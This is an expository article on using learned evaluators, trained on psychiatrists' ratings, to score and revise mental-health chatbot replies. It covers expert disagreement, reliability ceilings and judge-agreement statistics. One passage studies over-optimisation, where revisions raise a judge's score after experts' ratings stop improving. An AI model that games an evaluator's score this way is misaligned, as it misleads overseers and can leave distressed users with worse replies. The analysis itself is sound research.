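# Learned evaluators as feedback for improving language model responses

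## Learned evaluators, expert ratings and the refinement loop

A learned evaluator is a language model trained to score text as qualified people would. Experts first rate many responses by hand, and developers then train the model until its scores are close to the experts' ratings. The scores can be used to grade responses or as feedback to improve them. When a draft scores poorly, a second language model rewrites it and the evaluator scores the new version, and this repeats until the score is good enough. Most of the evidence on this method that involves clinicians comes from written support for people in mental distress.

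### A worked case

For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) gathered messages from counselling datasets and had several language models answer each one. One message begins "I struggle with a lot of negative thoughts and worries" and goes on to describe constant self-consciousness about weight. Qwen-3, a small open model, replied with sympathy and named the experience of "feeling trapped in negative thoughts and constant fears". Human raters with psychiatric training scored replies like this one from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The second column below gives their scores for this reply, and the third paraphrases the scoring guide's definition of each score.

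| Criterion | Expert score, first draft | Meaning of that score | Invented score, revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1 | No meaningful direction | 4 |
| Informativeness | 2 | Vague or generic suggestions | 4 |
| Relevance | 4 | On topic, somewhat broad | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | Meets professional standards | 5 |
| Empathy | 4 | Warm, could go deeper | 4 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | General encouragement | 4 |
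| Understanding | 5 | Reflects the person's situation | 5 |

The reply is kind and safe, but it gives the person nothing to do next. If an automatic scorer had given it the same marks, a system that acts on scores would send the draft back with a request for concrete steps. The revision might keep the opening, then suggest writing down one worry when it comes and what triggered it, and seeing a doctor or therapist if the thoughts about weight start to change how the person eats. This revision and the scores in the last column are made up for illustration; the message, the draft and the first set of scores are real.

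The generator is the language model that writes and revises responses. The rubric consists of the seven criteria and their written scales, and an expert rating is a score that a qualified person gives using the rubric. A judge is any language model that scores responses. A learned evaluator is a judge whose weights have been trained on experts' ratings or preferences. TheraJudge, a model for scoring therapeutic replies, is one example. The refinement loop is the cycle of drafting, scoring and revising one response. It ends when a stopping rule is met, such as a minimum score or a maximum number of rounds.

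Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, write the loop down formally. Let c be the user's message and r a draft. The evaluator E maps the pair to seven scores, and the generator's revising step G takes the message, the draft and the scores and returns a new draft r′:

E(c, r) = (y₁, …, y₇), with each y between 1 and 5

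r′ = G(c, r, E(c, r))

The formal aim is for E to score the final draft better than the first on at least one criterion. This allows a response to get worse on one criterion while improving on another, although Rahman and colleagues add in prose that revision should leave satisfactory criteria alone. Because the aim defines improvement by E's own scores, a loop can also meet it while clinicians see no improvement.

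### What a judge returns

Judges differ in where their criteria come from and in the form of their output. The simplest is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model given scoring instructions but no extra training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a widely used instruction of this sort, which tells the model to compare two assistants' answers for qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, give a brief explanation and then name a winner. Anyone can change the rubric by editing the prompt, but *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that the output may shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness of text generation. *Verdict* (2025), which describes a software library for building judges, presents further training as one alternative. Trained judges can also be smaller and cheaper to run.

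A reward model in its usual form outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same request, one of which people preferred. Under the common Bradley–Terry formulation, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b))

where R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. A reward of 2.3 therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a 2 for informativeness, which a rubric ties to a description. The criteria lie implicit in the training data, and the model usually gives no explanation. A reward model is a learned evaluator in the sense used here if the preferences behind it came from experts; many reward models learn from ordinary users or from other language models.

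Other evaluators return more than one number, or return prose. Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models from generative ones, which write a critique, and semi-scalar ones, which produce both a critique and a number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that a scalar model returns the same number every time, so asking it again adds nothing, whereas a model that writes critiques can produce several for the same response, and a developer can pool the resulting scores. The simulated psychiatric clinic in *MentalHospital* (2026) uses five separately trained evaluators, each covering a different quality, such as empathy or diagnostic rigour. Each writes an assessment based on a rubric and ends with a rating from 1 to 5.

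For prose output, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish an explanation, which gives the reasoning behind a score, from feedback, which suggests improvements. For example, "The reply offers no next step" explains a low mark for guidance, while "Add one thing the person could try tonight" is feedback and is much closer to an instruction that a generator can follow.

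### Four uses of a score

The oldest use of learned evaluators is measurement. A developer scores many replies from two chatbots and compares the average scores, without using them to change the replies. Random errors on single replies tend to cancel in the average, so a fairly noisy evaluator may still rank the chatbots correctly.

A score can also decide which of several drafts the user sees. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses best-of-N selection, in which a generator with fixed weights writes N complete responses to one question (N ranges from 4 to 40), the judge scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is chosen. The judge only needs to rank the drafts correctly, so it does not matter if all its scores are a point too high. But the chosen response cannot be better than the best draft, so if no draft contains a usable next step, the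 response will not either.

Revision can go beyond the existing drafts, but it requires more from the judge, which must locate the fault. Zhang and colleagues' judge first reads the question, the response and the rubric, and picks one to three faults from a fixed list of eight. In a separate step, without seeing the rubric, it turns those choices into written advice, and the generator writes one new response. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) places a judge between the generator and the user. The judge scores each reply against a clinical scheme for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for change, and returns either ALLOW or REVISE, with written feedback if it returns REVISE. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose system, uses one model to draft, another to give feedback and a third to edit.

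The remaining use is training the generator, where an algorithm uses the score as a reward and changes the generator's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues compute the reward from a list of criteria, each with a weight and a true-or-false verdict from the judge. They add the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divide by the sum of the positive weights. For example, if a rubric has two desirable features worth 5 and 3 and a harmful feature worth −4, a response with the first desirable feature and the harmful one earns (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. After training, the generator responds without the judge, but it may have learned the judge's errors.

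Selection and revision are the two uses of a learned evaluator that matter most for refining a response. Both leave the generator's weights unchanged and act on a single reply while its reader waits, so an error affects that reply directly instead of being averaged out over many. They also combine easily. For instance, Rahman and colleagues run up to eight rounds of revision and then keep the highest-scoring draft, which may not be the last.

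### Why automate the expert

Learned evaluators are attractive mostly because clinicians are scarce relative to the number of conversations. More than a billion people live with a mental health condition, according to World Health Organization data in UN Geneva's *WHO sounds alarm as mental health conditions soar past one billion worldwide* (2025). The global median is 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and PAHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* adds that low- and middle-income countries face extreme shortages. Few of those workers have time to rate chatbot replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes drawing on more than 170 clinicians over several months. Some wrote model answers, some rated replies and some advised, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses.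 The same document estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people a week for every hundred million users. Research also takes many ratings. Badawi and colleagues needed 70,000 expert scores to rate ten replies to each of 1,000 messages on seven criteria. Clinicians can't review every draft of every reply through several rounds of revision before a distressed person gets an answer, but an evaluator that had really learned their standards could do so in seconds.

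### The argument in five premises

Chehbouni and colleagues find four assumptions behind the general enthusiasm for language models as judges: that they can stand in for human raters, evaluate well, scale, and are cheap. Using a judge in a refinement loop needs more justification than this, because the loop changes the response the user reads.

1. Experts' ratings identify the better responses.
2. The evaluator reproduces those ratings on single responses.
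3. The generator can turn the evaluator's output into better drafts.
4. The evaluator stays right about the drafts that the loop produces.
5. Text with better ratings is better for the person who reads it.

The first premise concerns the human raters. Adding more clinicians will help if their ratings scatter around a sound judgement, but it will only repeat the mistake if they share a blind spot or work from a rubric that leaves out something important. Chehbouni and colleagues raise this objection to the whole practice of validating judges by their agreement with human scores, since agreement proves little if those scores do not measure what they are supposed to measure.

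Premise 2 specifies single responses because the loop acts on one response at a time, and an error in one score can change whether that response is revised. In the worked case, the experts gave the Qwen-3 reply 1 for guidance, and four prompted judges came within a point of that. The experts also gave 1 for guidance to the counselling dataset's own reply to the same message, but the same judges gave it 3, 3, 3 and 4. A loop that passed any draft with at least 3 on every criterion would have sent that reply out unrevised.

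Even a correct score may not help the generator improve its response. A 1 for guidance does not indicate which step to suggest, and a revision can satisfy the feedback while losing something the feedback did not mention. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a client is motivated to track their blood glucose, and the first draft ends with a question about what changes they are considering. After feedback that the draft needed more affirmation and collaboration, the revision offers warm support but drops the question. A clinician on the research team rated the revision 2, while the best revisions earned 5, because the question had given the client a chance to voice their own reasons for change.

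Premise 4 is easy to overlook because an evaluator may pass every test on ordinary drafts and still misjudge responses inside the loop. Unlike its training examples, the revisions are written to raise its score. Selecting the highest-scoring draft adds to the problem, since that draft is more likely than the others to be overrated. With enough revision and selection, the score can keep rising after experts' ratings have stopped improving, which is known as over-optimisation.

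Each of these premises can be partly true. A mediocre evaluator might still catch the worst drafts, which could be useful. Clinicians who took no part in building the system could also test premises 2 to 4 together by rating first and final drafts without knowing which is which. If they prefer the final drafts, the loop improved those messages, even if the evaluator is flawed.

Such a test cannot check premise 5, because it still relies on a clinician's rating as the measure. Kim and colleagues state that their clinical scheme measures qualities of communication, and that higher scores do not directly imply better mental health for users. A rater judges whether a reply is good practice, but the user may follow the advice, ignore it, or return to the chatbot the next night instead of calling a friend. Finding out which happens requires a study of users over time.

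## How far experts agree with one another

The first premise was that experts' ratings identify the better responses. If one clinician gives a reply a 2 and another gives it a 4, an evaluator trained on their ratings has no single standard to learn. Which clinician supplied the training data then determines whether a refinement loop revises the reply or sends it out. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how often psychiatrists disagree in this way in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*.

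### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The research team wrote synthetic messages about problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales together, practising on spare examples and discussing their disagreements. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model wrote each one, on eight factors scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

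The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than between raters. For a single rater, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. Likelihood and severity of harm had the next lowest values, 0.161 and 0.186. Scores on these two factors correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished between them. Pooling all eight factors gave an ICC of 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation came from the responses.

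The psychiatrists disagreed more on some topics than others. The average distance between a rating and the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings was 0.60 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, 0.56 for delusions and 0.46 for ADHD. For comparison, ratings of 3, 4 and 4 give a distance of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The difference between topics is therefore modest on average, although the six responses the psychiatrists disagreed on most all concerned suicide or self-harm.

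The widest gap between raters was on boundaries, or how clearly a reply conveys the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 92% of the responses a 2, while Rater A gave scores from 3 to 5. Of the responses A rated 4, C rated 96% a 2. A loop that sent back drafts scoring below 3 on this factor would return nearly every draft if it used C's ratings and almost none if it used A's.

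In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and accepted limited responses as long as they couldn't hurt anyone. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot cannot observe these, C gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

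### Noise or clinical philosophy

Averaging expert ratings corrects for disagreement that is noise, but when experts disagree because they hold different clinical philosophies, the average represents nobody's judgement. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different philosophies, and their clearest example is boundaries. On their rubric, a 4 means the chatbot clearly states its role and recommends professional care when warranted, while a 2 means it gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Averaging psychiatrist A's 4 and psychiatrist C's 2 gives a 3, which describes a mildly over-directive reply with a partial disclaimer, and neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way.

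Jafari and colleagues also doubt that more discussion would help, because the psychiatrists had already calibrated their ratings and further agreement would require someone to give up a defensible position. Longer discussion might only produce conformity. They don't expect more experts to help either. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. But this split is weak evidence that the psychiatrists hold different philosophies, since confused or careless raters would split too.

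Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the team measured it. The boundaries scale uses a single score for both whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends care when needed. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor but contains no disclaimer fits half the description of a 4 and half the description of a 2, and A and C seem to have scored different halves. If they had scored the two separately, they might have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that is a narrower question.

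Raters can also disagree because they have to choose a single score. Two psychiatrists might both consider 3 and 4 reasonable, but one picks 3 and the other 4. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate this effect from lapses of attention and from real differences in interpretation. They suggest letting raters mark every score they find reasonable. In their test on toxic online comments, the judge chosen the usual way, by its agreement with a single "correct" label, performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by their method.

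A low ICC can also mean that the responses were too similar. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the three psychiatrists' average scores on the two harm factors all lay between 3.9 and 4.8. When most responses score near the top of the scale, even small disagreements between raters outweigh the differences between responses. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports an extreme case. Four raters scored how far chatbots had come in recognising a user's delusions, and the agreement statistic was below zero for four chatbots that never left the first stage, even though the raters agreed on those chatbots most.

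Clinicians have agreed much better in other studies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues gave raters training, regular feedback and a 30-item form that led to one of four categories, and 229 of 1,350 pairs (17%) differed. In the earlier *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), Belli, Bentley and colleagues had clinicians try an early rubric for chatbot safety around suicide with little training, and pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time.

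The better agreement probably has several causes. Many items on the later form concern specific acts, such as giving the user a working crisis line. The conversations also ranged from good practice to serious failures, which makes them easier to tell apart than 360 mostly decent replies. All the raters worked for the same company, so they may have shared habits that three psychiatrists with different backgrounds did not.

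The same raters can agree more on some judgments than on others. The four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* reached a single-rater ICC of 0.82 on the stage of recognition but only 0.51 on "interpretation". In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Agreement can be limited even when raters have only two options. OpenAI asked clinicians only whether a response was desirable or undesirable, and they agreed 71–77% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement if both answers were equally common.

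Experts still disagree somewhat when they use narrow rubrics. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 11 rounds of clinical review to refine 22 safety criteria for conversations with teenagers. At least two of three clinicians then chose the same category in 612 of 658 cases. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a criterion applied at all. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Even where agreement is high, a clinician like C might follow the rubric and still think its questions are the wrong ones.

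Agreement improved between the two VERA-MH studies, so agreement as poor as Jafari and colleagues found is probably avoidable. But C's run of 2s is too regular to be random error, and the interview provides a sensible reason for it. The evidence for coherent outlooks is weaker on the harm factors. Jafari and colleagues interpret C's scores there, which were the highest, as seeing more danger, but a 5 on their printed rubric means no foreseeable harm. If the rubric is right, C, the strictest psychiatrist, considered the responses safer than the others did. A more direct test would be for the psychiatrists to rate the same responses again some weeks later. Their scores should stay much the same if they reflect a clinical philosophy rather than random error. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody yet knows how consistent their individual ratings are.

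### The ceiling on an evaluator

Suppose for now that the disagreement is random. Each rating is then the true quality of the response plus an error that is unrelated to the other raters' errors. Averaging k raters leaves the quality unchanged and divides the variance of the error by k. If one rater has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

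With ρ = 0.269 and k = 3, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report for three averaged raters. A reliability of 0.9 would require about 25 psychiatrists and 72,000 ratings for the same 360 responses.

Errors in the ratings also limit how well any evaluator can appear to perform. Even an evaluator that always returned the true quality would correlate with the ratings only as highly as the square root of their reliability. That correlation would be about 0.52 for one psychiatrist's ratings and 0.72 for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings.

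| Raters averaged | Reliability, all factors pooled | Highest possible correlation | Reliability, boundaries only | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

These limits are approximate. The true limits may be somewhat higher, because this form of ICC counts a constant difference in strictness between raters as disagreement, while correlation ignores it. The limits also depend on which model wrote the responses, so a limit calculated from one model's responses may be wrong for another's. The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries in GPT-5's responses, with an average distance of 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest.

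An evaluator that correlates at 0.6 with the average of three psychiatrists would not be far below the maximum, though 0.6 may look mediocre. *What Users Cannot See* warns against comparing such a figure with the correlation between two individual psychiatrists, because an average contains less error than a single rating. Two psychiatrists would correlate at only about 0.27, so an evaluator that reached 0.5 against the average might wrongly seem nearly twice as good as an expert. A fairer comparison is the correlation between one psychiatrist and the average of the other two, which would be about 0.34 under the same assumptions.

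He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, use this kind of baseline for software tasks, such as rating code summaries. They compare each human rater with the median of the others and the judge with the median of the whole panel. The best judges from three earlier studies all fell below the human baseline overall. Some had seemed to beat people on items that the human raters disputed, but choosing items for that disagreement automatically lowers the human score. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that rater appeared to have the same advantage.

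The Spearman–Brown calculation depends on the errors being random, which Jafari and colleagues deny. If they are right, a larger panel only gives a more precise average of the outlooks it happens to include. Psychiatrist A's average score for boundaries was 3.82 and psychiatrist C's was 2.13. A panel split evenly between psychiatrists like A and like C would average about 3.0, while one with four like A for every one like C would average about 3.5. Whoever recruits the panel would therefore set the standard, perhaps without realising it.

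The 0.52 limit would change as well, because it applies to an evaluator that gives everyone the same score. C's ratings for boundaries are easy to predict, so an evaluator trained to imitate C could match most of them exactly.

### Learning from disagreement

Research on other subjective tasks suggests that differences between raters are often predictable rather than purely random. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used information about raters, including their demographics and opinions about online content, to predict how they would rate potentially offensive text. This information improved predictions of individual ratings by 22% over a baseline and predictions of the variance among raters by 33%.

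One way to preserve disagreement is to predict the whole spread of ratings. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition to do this. In one of their examples, four people rated how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" matches "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean, 1.25, indicates a weak match, which none of them reported, but a predicted distribution can show that the raters split into a low group and a high group. The organisers score such predictions by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to match the real ratings, so predicting a 4 when the rater gave a 5 counts as only a small error. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) also models the full distribution on graded scales, and tests whether disagreement between raters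 can be predicted from the text alone.

In mental health, *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) takes a related approach to ambiguous questions about triage and documentation. Eight experts annotated the answer options, and the researchers turned their differing views into a preference score for each option.

Asking a general-purpose model to estimate the spread may not work well. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on problems that have one checkable answer. On items that divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons, though asking the ordinary models to reason step by step helped them.

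The other main approach is to model each rater separately. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave language models examples of a person's past ratings and had them predict that person's next one. Combining the predictions for several people also gave competitive estimates of the overall spread of ratings. The two approaches need different data, according to *Venire* (2024). Predicting disagreement directly requires several ratings of each item, but not a record of who gave them. Modelling raters does require that record, but different people can rate different items, which helps when clinicians have little time.

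Separate models also preserve minority views. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority votes hide the views of groups that are rare among raters, such as older adults judging statements about ageing. Similarly, taking the median of the three psychiatrists' scores would almost always discard C's standard for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, so that developers can label the ratings by outlook. A crisis line could then give more weight to the outlook that suits its callers, but developers of a general-purpose chatbot do not know who its next user will be.

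A refinement loop could use these predictions to look for a draft that is acceptable under every outlook. Adding a sentence that says the chatbot is not a professional would probably raise C's score without lowering A's. It could lose B's approval, though, if it made the reply too cold. If no draft satisfied all three, the loop could hand the conversation to a person. Jafari and colleagues likewise suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour.

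Scoring only the qualities that experts already agree on would be simpler, but in Jafari and colleagues' data this would first exclude boundaries and the two harm factors, which matter most when someone is in danger. Rewriting those items as narrower questions, as the VERA-MH team did, keeps them in the rubric, but someone still has to decide how much each answer should count.

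## How agreement between a judge and experts is calculated

The argument for refinement loops assumes that the judge reproduces experts' ratings on single responses (premise 2). To check this, a developer runs the judge on responses that experts have already rated and compares the two sets of scores. Researchers summarise the comparison with any of about ten statistics, and a judge that looks excellent on one can look useless on another.

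Three hypothetical judges illustrate the differences. An expert scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4. The generous judge scores every reply one point too high, the erratic judge scores each reply one point too high or too low, and the flat judge gives every reply a 3.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Generous judge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Erratic judge | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
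| Flat judge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### Counting matches

Percentage agreement is the number of responses that the judge and the expert score the same, divided by the total number. It treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. On this measure, the flat judge, whose score doesn't depend on the response, ranks above the other two judges.

Agreement within one point counts a match whenever the judge's score and the experts' score differ by 0 or 1. This is very lenient on a five-point scale, because a judge that always answered 4 would match every response that experts scored 3, 4 or 5.

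Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the expert each gave every score as often as they actually did, but assigned the scores to replies at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The flat judge matches the expert on one reply in four, which is the rate expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

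Plain kappa still ignores the size of a miss. Weighted kappa, in its common squared form, takes size into account:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared gap between the judge's score and the expert's, and Dₑ is the average squared gap when their scores are paired at random. For the generous judge, Dₒ is 1 and Dₑ is 3.5, so agreement is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. We can't tell from this value whether the judge is generally lenient or its errors are scattered.

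Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, but its Dₑ is calculated from everyone's pooled ratings. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and several kinds of scale. But it measures agreement across the whole panel, so it can be fairly high when three clinicians agree closely with each other and the judge is bad. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make this objection to agreement coefficients in general, since the aim is to compare the judge with the group.

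### Order and distance

Rank correlation measures whether judge and expert put the responses in the same order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses. It ignores leniency completely, so the generous judge gets a perfect 1. Ties are common on a five-point scale and require a slightly different calculation. For the flat judge, which ties everything, the statistic has no value at all.

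The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in one version for consistency and another for absolute agreement. Both start from a grid with a row for each of n responses and a column for each of k raters. An analysis of variance splits the variation in the grid into three mean squares: MSR for differences between responses, MSC for differences in strictness between raters, and MSE for whatever is left over. Badawi and colleagues use these formulas:

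ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE)

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n)

The consistency version, ICC(C,1), leaves out MSC, so it isn't lowered when a judge always scores one point too high. The absolute version, ICC(A,1), includes MSC and is lowered by that offset.

Mean bias is the average of the judge's score minus the expert's. A positive value means that the judge is lenient, but errors in opposite directions cancel, and the erratic judge has a bias of exactly 0. Root mean squared error (RMSE) prevents the cancelling by squaring each error before averaging and taking the square root at the end. It combines two kinds of error:

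RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

| Measure | Generous | Erratic | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa (squared) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 | undefined |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
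| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mean bias | +1.00 | 0 | +0.50 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The generous and erratic judges have the same RMSE, but a refinement loop could use only one of them with confidence. If the expert would pass only reply 4, the developer can set the generous judge's pass mark at 5 and get every decision right. No pass mark works for the erratic judge, which scores reply 3 above reply 4. Bias and consistency therefore need separate figures. (With four replies the statistics are rough, which is why the erratic judge's absolute ICC comes out above its consistency.)

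Agreement also needs to be calculated separately for each criterion, because an average across criteria can hide how much a judge's bias differs between them. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four current models with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 was almost unbiased on partnership (−0.02 points) but overrated the same sessions by 1.17 points on overall quality.

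Kiuchi and colleagues also had each model score every session three times. The ICC between a model's own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and criterion. Models with consistent scores were not necessarily closer to the experts, and even the flat judge would give the same scores on every run.

### Rare failures

Most chatbot responses are safe, so agreement on safety is easy to reach but hard to interpret. In an invented example, experts find 20 unsafe responses among 1,000. The judge also flags 20, but only 10 of them are responses the experts found unsafe.

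| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Experts: safe | 10 | 970 | 980 |

The judge and the experts each flag 20 of the 1,000 responses as unsafe, but only 10 responses are flagged by both. They therefore agree on 980 responses, or 98%. A judge that never flagged anything would also reach 98%. Kappa (κ) is more informative because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement here is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. By a common convention that is "moderate" agreement, yet the judge missed half of the unsafe responses.

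Sensitivity and specificity are simpler measures that describe the problem directly. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes, here 970 of 980, or 99%. Unlike kappa, neither depends on how common unsafe responses are. If only 20 responses in 10,000 were unsafe and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, kappa would fall to about 0.15.

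This dependence can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B scores higher on ordinary accuracy (90% to 85%) and on kappa calculated from the same counts (0.42 to 0.38), although it missed 16 more violations.

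Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, because developers often use judges to compare how often two chatbots misbehave, and J is the fraction of the true difference that shows up in the judge's figures. Judge A does better on this measure, with 0.61 to judge B's 0.49. If one chatbot breaks the policy 10 percentage points more often than another, the measured gap will average 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B.

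J gives the two error rates equal weight, which is better suited to comparing chatbots than to a refinement loop. In a loop, a false alarm causes one unnecessary revision, while a miss lets an unsafe reply reach someone who may be in crisis. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore be reported separately, and the test set should contain enough unsafe examples to estimate sensitivity well. With only 20, an observed sensitivity of 50% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Deliberately adding unsafe responses to the test set narrows that range, but it also changes percentage agreement and kappa, so they no longer reflect agreement on ordinary traffic.

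### When nearly every response scores well

A similar problem affects the ICC on rating scales. If two raters are equally strict and make independent errors of the same size, the ICC is approximately

ICC ≈ variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance of one rater's errors)

Suppose that a judge and an expert each err with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1 point, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. If nearly all the responses are good and their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, the ICC is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25), or 0.20, even though the raters are just as accurate.

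Safety ratings are especially prone to clustering in a narrow range. For the nine chatbots in Badawi and colleagues' study, the experts' average safety scores all fell between 4.46 and 4.96. A low ICC on such data is poor evidence that a judge cannot recognise danger. Nor does a low RMSE show that it can, since a judge that gave every reply a 5 would also have a low RMSE. Testing whether a judge recognises danger requires a test set that includes some dangerous replies.

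### One response or a thousand

A judge's errors on single responses can largely disappear from its average for a chatbot. Take a judge whose score for any one response is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Averaging over 1,000 conversations divides that by the square root of 1,000:

0.8 / √1000 ≈ 0.025

This judge is very accurate at the system level, where each chatbot gets one average score. If two chatbots truly differ by 0.1 points, it will order them correctly more than 99% of the time, and it could rank nine chatbots almost perfectly. It is mediocre at the response level. If its errors follow a bell curve, about one score in five is off by more than a point. It picks the better of two drafts that truly differ by half a point only about two times in three.

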